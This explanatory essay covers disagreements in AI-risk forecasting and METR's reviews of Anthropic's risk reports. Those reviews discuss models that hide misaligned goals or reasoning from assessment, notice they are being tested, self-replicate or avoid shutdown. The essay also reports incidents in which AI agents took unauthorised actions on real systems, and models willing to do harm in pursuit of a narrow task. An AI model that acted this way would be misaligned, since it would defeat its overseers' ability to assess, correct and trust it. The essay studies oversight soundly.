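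Dai and colleagues point out that the team behind the collaboration (*Risk Analysis*, December 2025) preferred this measure to a likelihood ratio because the ratio ignores how probable the crux is. For example, an AI system seizing a city would change most people's minds, but it is a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen by 2030.

The answer to a question can inform both sides without bringing their forecasts closer together. One of the best cruxes the institute found would close the gap by about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair. The figure is low partly because a consistent forecaster's current probability is already the average of the probabilities she might hold later. If both sides assign a crux the same probability, neither side's forecast should rise or fall on average, so a crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about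 how likely it is.

In the example above, a sceptic might give the dangerous capability an 18% chance instead of 30%. If the true chance is halfway between, at 24%, the concerned person's forecast will fall on average from 20% to 18.8%, which narrows the gap by 1.2 points if the sceptic's own forecast hardly moves. But this average combines two very different outcomes. If evaluators find the capability, the concerned person's forecast rises to 34% and the gap gets much wider.

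One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said real demonstrations would influence them more than theory did, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such demonstrations. The definition may still cause problems in 2030, since a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report complained that one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others.

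Mostly, though, the two groups had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power. Popular subjects of argument, such as the near-term effect of AI on the economy, were weak cruxes for both. Whether their peers would change their minds mattered to both groups. That may be sensible, since a well-informed colleague's change of view is evidence, but a group can also keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change.

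The institute points out that if any single question could settle a large disagreement, the disagreement would probably be smaller already. Better cruxes may still exist. Dai and colleagues had eight AI models propose cruxes for 293 prediction-market questions and measured how far the market price moved when each crux was resolved. The best three, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times. But more capable models did better, and AI companies have since released stronger ones.

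### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

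Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
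| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four tests are far from independent, because the same general advance in language models lifted all four scores. Counted as one surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of two to four. If the tests were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would make the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on those in the other column.

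The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may simply have expected faster change in both AI and green technology, and been right only about AI. That would fit the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

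Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which these rules tend to predict well. The questions therefore gave forecasters little chance to show skill, and even less to show the kind of judgment needed to recognize an unprecedented danger.

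Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so deferring to the best short-range forecasters gives no clear guidance on who is right about 2100. The AI results do weaken one reason to trust the superforecasters' low figures, their record on other topics. But forecasters can underestimate AI's progress on tests without underestimating the danger of powerful AI. In the 2023 project, sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100 but differed enormously on the risk.

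Even the outcome in 2100 may not show which group was more accurate. The superforecasters' median probability that humanity would survive until then was 99.62%, and the experts' was 97%. The ratio is 1.03, so survival would barely favour the superforecasters. More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

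### An audience that did move

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard about AI risk for about 13 minutes. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their answers.

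The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and the rest stayed in the same band. The size of the shift depended on how much people said they already knew:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
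| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it shows little except that the evening did not raise experts' estimates. But it resembles the results of the two forecasting projects, in which well-informed people hardly changed their estimates. Experts have usually already taken an argument into account, so they have less to learn from it than people hearing it for the first time.

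Learning an argument doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, and one of them was the speaker whose case they were testing. About half of the audience did not complete both surveys. Those who did started with estimates far above the 5% median of AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and ended even further from it. They also became more confident, with newcomers gaining the most, but an hour with one persuasive advocate is a weak reason for a newcomer to feel much surer about a question that specialists can't settle.

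A rougher experiment suggests that people's estimates of AI risk depend a lot on which side they hear. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, members of the American public estimated the risk, read an argument for it and estimated again. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. AI Impacts describes the polls as small and scrappy. They included a control argument, which was only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music, and people responded to it much as they did to the real arguments. This suggests that some of the movement in any before-and-after survey may be noise.

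### Why the forecasters stayed apart

Unfamiliarity with AI safety seems unlikely to explain the disagreement in the 2023 project, because the sceptics had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk of catastrophe near one in a thousand. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the causation could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

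*Why They Disagree* (2025) examined what leading optimists and pessimists said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, and traced their differences mainly to forecasts and models of cause and effect rather than moral values. This matches the institute's findings but does not explain why people with access to the same arguments hold such different models.

One possibility is that they weigh long arguments differently. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. Hadshar cites a well-known example by Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated that by 2070:

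- powerful AI systems that plan and act will be feasible (65%)
- there will be strong incentives to build them (80%)
- systems that don't seek power will be much harder to build than tempting ones that do (40%)
- some will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).

Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps hold, and multiplied together they give about 14%. A sceptic who halves every estimate gets 0.8%, about sixteen times lower, even though the disagreement at any one step doesn't look vast.

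The concerned group could reply that the same arithmetic can make survival look unlikely. If survival depends on five things going right, each with a probability of 80%, its chance is 33%. People's estimates therefore depend heavily on whether they treat catastrophe or survival as the outcome that needs a long chain of events. The sceptics missed this point when they summarised the concerned group's position.

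Which of these framings people choose may depend on their priors, the probabilities they start from before considering the evidence. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they have the same priors, know each other's conclusions and know each other to be rational. If people do disagree, at least one of these assumptions must be false, and identical priors is an obvious candidate.

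People with different priors can still disagree even when they read the evidence identically. Suppose both sides see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. A sceptic at 0.1% moves to 1%, and a concerned person at 20% moves to 71%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 70. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 250 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming.

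Karger and colleagues favour a different explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when embarrassing feedback was less likely. In support, they found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were. Priors alone don't easily explain the overestimate, though people who spend their time with others who share their worries might make the same mistake without trying to confirm their views. The pattern in the forecasts could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks the danger comes from AI systems that nobody has built yet should make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100.

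Sceptics can have motives too. A commenter on the institute's results argued that concerned people have more at stake, because their work is among the most important in history if they are right. Superforecasters have less to lose by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2%, but they have a reputation for caution to protect.

Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. If the concerned group trusts long arguments in general, its members should rely on them in subjects they don't care about, where researchers could score the results. If they trust such arguments only about AI, special pleading is a more likely explanation. The institute has proposed studying whether the difference extends to other debates and whether trust in theoretical arguments correlates with accuracy.

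### Why agreement would have proved little

If the two sides had agreed on 10%, many readers would have taken that figure more seriously than either side's original estimate, though it could still be wrong. In the hydrogen forecasts, superforecasters and experts were only a dollar apart, and if they had talked until they agreed on $4.00, they would still have been $3.50 too low.

Meeting halfway does improve the average Brier score, but it does so whoever is right and whatever anyone has learned. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, the improvement is

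$$\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2$$

If both sides moved from their final medians of 0.12% and 20% to the midpoint, their average squared error would fall by about 0.01, whether or not the catastrophe happens. An analyst could get the same benefit by averaging the two numbers, without any debate. The tournament's results support this, because the median forecast on the 38 questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although hardly anyone had changed sides.

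Agreement on any figure other than the midpoint could make matters worse. If the true risk is close to 0.1% and eloquent opponents persuade the sceptics to raise their estimate to 20%, everyone ends up wrong, and an outside observer no longer sees the disagreement that was the only sign the figure was in doubt.

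## What have outside reviewers found in AI companies' risk arguments?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR published five reviews of risk arguments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Each time, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was low, and METR agreed but found weaknesses in the argument. In May 2026, METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion based on other evidence. No catastrophe has since proved these conclusions wrong, and later events give some support to two of METR's objections.

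### Five reviews of one company

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of the company's risk arguments. It was written as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous AI. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

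Three of METR's reviews deal with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). The other two deal with the risk that AI takes over research, especially research on AI itself, and speeds up progress dangerously: *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026).

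| Review | Claim reviewed | Access | Main flaws found | Verdict on the argument | Verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Unredacted drafts, internal review, staff interviews | Too confident that hidden reasoning would show | Adequate overall | Agreed |
| METR, March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Model may know when it is being tested; little evidence on the limits of its abilities | Several weak subclaims | Agreed |
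| METR, May 2026 | Risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Non-public supplement, written answers | Survey small, coarse and miscounted; partial automation neglected | Inadequate | Agreed, on other evidence |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models was low in July 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Evidence can't confidently rule out misalignment | Far from adequate | Agreed, as a best guess |
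| METR, November 2026 | Risk from automated research was low in July 2026, and an early-warning threshold not yet crossed | Private report, extensive internal data | Threshold may already have been crossed | Doubtful on the threshold | Agreed that the risk was low |

### What changed under review

For the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions the argument seemed to depend on and asked the company to confirm them. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, 17 minor and six significant. The published version listed 12, nine minor and three significant. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic's revisions and answers must have resolved more than 11 of the original issues.

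This is good evidence that the review improved the report. But as with the business plans in the devil's advocacy experiments, a better-argued document doesn't necessarily contain a more accurate judgment.

METR's main remaining objection concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought a model might need very little reasoning to act on a bad goal, so the goal might never appear in anything it wrote. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited, but the possibility made it slightly less confident in the conclusion.

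METR also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning the results that would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently. It made a similar complaint in March 2026, when it found few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. Such predictions would let a company get outcome feedback on part of its argument without waiting for a catastrophe. If Anthropic had named ten tasks that the model could not do, anyone with access to the model could have tested it on them.

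The March review contained two major disagreements, one about this lack of evidence on what Opus 4.6 could do and the other about tests of the model's behaviour. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and their good behaviour is weaker evidence when they can. Suppose the tests would expose 90% of badly misaligned models that didn't notice the test, and none that did. If half of such models noticed, the tests would expose only 45% overall. METR rated itself "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment. The whole case rested on four claims, including this one, but METR still agreed with the overall conclusion.

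METR downgraded or dropped several other objections because of private answers from Anthropic. In one exchange, METR learned that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments. METR (2026) also reviewed a revised version of the report, dated 3 March.

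### A survey of sixteen employees

The May 2026 review is the most detailed example of an outside reviewer critiquing one of these arguments. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company and therefore could not automate AI research. The company treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Most of its relevant tests were no longer informative because its models had become too good at them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

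The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

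One of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR privately that this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. A correct summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and removed the objection when it updated its review. It advised readers to use the original review, which assessed the report as METR had received it.

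The wording of the options matters more than the one missing answer out of 16, which makes little difference to the risk. If all 16 employees had privately thought there was a 30% chance that the model could replace a researcher, all of them would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same sentence, even though 30% is far from very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people give any percentage.

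Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk. It could therefore discover misunderstandings that made the model look too capable, but would have missed any among the 11 reassuring answers. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and rated this a minor issue.

The survey opened with a statement that the company would use employees' answers to help rule out a higher level of danger. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this framing might nudge people towards the expected answer. It also doubted that employees could judge such things well, because its own randomised trials had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on people's work.

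METR also counted the small sample as a minor issue. If one in ten of the company's staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. A larger survey would have reduced that problem, but even thousands of answers to the same coarse question would not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 40% chance.

A perfect survey would also have left METR's most important objection unanswered. Anthropic had looked for full automation of AI research, and METR pointed out that AI could speed up research enormously without it. For instance, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. A standard formula for speeding up part of a process shows how large the effect could be. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the steps follow one another, then

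$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole process runs about 5.3 times as fast. Real research may speed up less, because experiments also have to wait for computing power. But a company that asks only whether AI can replace a researcher would miss the speed-up. Heuer designed the first step of ACH, listing the hypotheses, to prevent this kind of mistake.

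METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so. Information that Anthropic shared privately also helped, but METR did not think it was enough by itself.

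The review improved the argument by giving readers different reasons for the same belief, and METR was right not to reject the conclusion merely because the company had defended it badly. But the judgment didn't change, so this is not an example of challenge making a judgment more accurate.

### Relying on what had not happened

METR had relied on similar evidence in March. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of new abilities.

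This is outcome evidence, which a team deciding whether to release a model doesn't have. In both cases METR reviewed the argument after Anthropic had released the model, so the reviews show little about how well METR could have judged the risk beforehand.

A few months without incident are stronger evidence against a dangerous model if such a model would probably have been noticed in that time. Companies and scientists would have had strong reasons to publicise a model that could automate a whole field. If there were an 80% chance of hearing about such a model within months, hearing nothing would cut the odds that it existed to a fifth of what they were. A model with hidden bad goals might behave well for much longer. If the chance of a visible incident in its first few weeks were only 10%, seeing none would cut the odds by just a tenth. The months without incident were therefore better support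 for METR's conclusion about automated research in May than the weeks without incident were for its conclusion about sabotage in March.

### A best guess from a single document

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also has a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

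Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this case in October using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

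A model's limited ability becomes less reassuring with each new model. METR had also cited it in 2025, when it still found the risk argument adequate overall. Its verdicts on Anthropic's arguments became harsher over the following year, but this doesn't prove that the company's reasoning got worse. The models, claims and access also changed, and an argument that was adequate for a weak model may not be enough for a strong one.

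Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic had a similar veto over METR's review in May, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. This gave some protection against a silent veto, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

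### The early-warning threshold

METR had much greater access for the November review, which was part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

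Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's (2026) summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August public report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

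The private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just under two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

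METR's broader estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On the company's main capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below two. Anthropic could defend its public wording as a summary of its central estimate, but readers couldn't tell from that wording how close the estimate was to two.

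Shortly before METR published its findings on 5 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic stated in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

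The five-day gap doesn't show that METR's review caused the change. Anthropic had already signalled that it was close, and it knew its own data better than METR did. The company also didn't confirm METR's finding exactly, because METR was describing models from July and Anthropic was partly describing models it hadn't built yet.

The filing gives more support to METR's objection from May. At that time, Anthropic treated full automation as the outcome to rule out. Six months later, it said that AI had brought the company to the threshold for dramatic acceleration. AI was still far from doing all the work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a critic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI development tasks. METR had therefore identified a gap in the argument, though the gap didn't make the conclusion about Opus 4.6 wrong.

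### Reviews of other companies

No other AI company seems to have had a comparable series of public reviews. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its review of the methodology for gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable models. It had also used a similar checklist of assumptions when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might operate outside the companies' control. It made its own assessment instead of checking the companies' own arguments, so the results don't show whether Google, Meta and OpenAI reason about risk better or worse than Anthropic.

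The public record contains many more criticisms of Anthropic's arguments than of its competitors', partly because Anthropic published long arguments and let outsiders read the private versions. A company that published a single reassuring paragraph would give reviewers much less to criticise.

### Who checks the reviewer?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, citing as precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October the company announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access"). Under this arrangement Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

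Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison with banking is badly wrong. Bank supervisors have the force of law, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic also employs thousands of people. METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to turn the job down.

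Gyges also objects to METR's financial ties. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also points to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. It funded the organisation from which METR later separated, as well as a RAND programme that gave METR ten million dollars, though Gyges can't prove that anyone intended the money for METR from the start. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and was one of the four people who wrote the 2025 report that METR reviewed.

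In their guidance, US banking regulators ask for challengers with enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about change. METR clearly has expertise. It has some influence, since Anthropic revised its reports in response to objections, but it cannot make the company do anything. Its independence is the most disputed of the three.

The reviews are evidence that METR doesn't just approve whatever Anthropic writes. A reviewer trying to please the company would hardly have published the missing survey answer or suggested that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. Anthropic disclosed that answer in private correspondence, so outsiders could not have found it. But a sympathetic reviewer might criticise the details freely and still be too willing to accept the conclusion. METR has accepted it all five times. In the three reviews that graded individual issues, it never used its most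 serious grade, "critical", which would have meant disagreeing with the conclusion. We would expect this if the risk was low, but also if METR was too lenient. Nobody has measured how likely METR was to notice a fatal flaw, and how much its agreement should reassure anyone depends partly on that.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore proposes that outside evaluators concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but could judge their interpretation of the evidence for themselves. Competent evaluators would gain a reputation, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

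Cotra's proposal answers part of Gyges's objection, because a reviewer's friendships can't easily distort how other people read public data. Those friendships could still influence which questions the reviewer asks and what the reviewer requests from the company, and publication gives nobody the power to act on a bad result. Cotra also accepts that companies will need to redact some information. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, for example, described its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

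Six weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how difficult the proposal would be to follow. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up. That is a serious reason if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions could also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered without seeing what the company removed.

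METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Independent readers would be especially useful in such a case because they might reasonably interpret the evidence differently. Even so, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Those people had to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

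### What the incidents of 2026 can test

In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes some of these incidents. None was a catastrophe, which is consistent with METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low. But this is only weak evidence that the risk was low, because a summer without a catastrophe was likely even if the risk was several times higher than Anthropic claimed.

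Most of the comparison also fails because the reviews covered particular models. Incidents involving OpenAI's agents can't test a review of Anthropic's argument. The UK AI Security Institute's tests involved Claude Mythos 5, while the March and May reviews covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The August risk report did cover Mythos 5, but Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review after the incidents were public, so the incidents can't test their foresight. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report, so readers can at least compare two accounts of the same case.

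Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company had missed it in its first search of about 141,000 records, and found it in August while gathering material to share with METR. So when METR took reassurance from the absence of major incidents in its March review, an incident had already happened that neither organisation appears to have known about. METR's statement was not false, because it was about public use and the incident happened during testing. But the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it depended on how thoroughly anyone had searched for them.

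The same discovery supports one of METR's criticisms. In March, METR had noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. In its 2025 review, METR had also made recommendations about tracking incidents. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

But the incidents may not have revealed a new kind of problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company says it had described both faults in the models in earlier publications. If so, reviewers and developers already knew about these tendencies but didn't know how far the models would take them outside a simulation.

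The incidents seem to have changed the companies' behaviour more than the reviews did. Cotra reports that after the incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed down part of their training to improve safety. The visible changes from METR's reviews were mostly to the reports, such as clearer arguments and a corrected account of a survey, though METR may have had more influence in private.

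## How much should a review that finds no fatal flaw raise confidence?

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in all five of its reviews, but nobody knows how often METR would notice a fatal flaw in one of these arguments. How much a review that finds no fatal flaw should raise confidence depends mostly on that rate. When researchers plant serious errors in medical papers, journal reviewers find about a third of them at best. At that rate, a clean review lowers a 30% chance of a fatal flaw only to about 25%. The best AI reviewers find 70–80% of planted errors, which would lower it to around 10%. But researchers can plant only provable mistakes, and many disputes about AI risk are about how much weight to give the evidence.

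### The arithmetic of a clean review

A fatal flaw, here, is a mistake serious enough that the argument no longer supports its conclusion. A clean review reports no such flaw, though it may list smaller problems. Let *p* be the chance, before the review, that the argument has a fatal flaw. The catch rate *d* is the chance that the reviewer reports a fatal flaw if there is one, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the chance that the reviewer reports one in a sound argument. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a flaw after a clean review:

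$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If 300 of 1,000 safety cases have a fatal flaw, a reviewer who catches 30% of flaws and wrongly rejects 10% of sound cases will pass 210 flawed cases and 630 sound ones. Her approval therefore lowers the chance of a fatal flaw from 30% to 25%. A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws and wrongly rejects sound cases at the same rate will pass only 60 flawed cases and 630 sound ones, so her approval lowers the chance to about 9%.

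The weaker reviewer passes 84% of the cases she sees, so her approval means little. A clean review multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). If *d* and *f* are equal, this is 1 and the review is worthless. For instance, someone who objects to 30% of arguments regardless of their merits leaves the chance of a flaw at its original 30%.

A second clean review helps if the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's. If another reviewer who catches 30% of flaws also finds none, the chance of a flaw falls from 25% to about 21%. It would take six such reviews to match one from the reviewer who catches 80%. If the second reviewer would pass exactly the same cases as the first, the chance stays at 25%, no matter how many similar reviewers the company adds.

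### Planted errors in medical papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the BMJ, a British medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, the median reviewer found two errors and 16% found none. *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of peer review research, points out that nobody found more than five.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a larger trial of whether training helps, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They sent about 600 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a full day of training, others received a package to study at home, and a control group received nothing. On the second paper, the home-study group found an average of 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96,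 and the control group 2.13. Six months later the advantage was no longer clear. Cochrane, which reviews health research, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and likewise concluded that it may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%, and 3.0 in the third. The papers were poor enough to deserve rejection, and most reviewers still recommended it. Even in the control group, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper.

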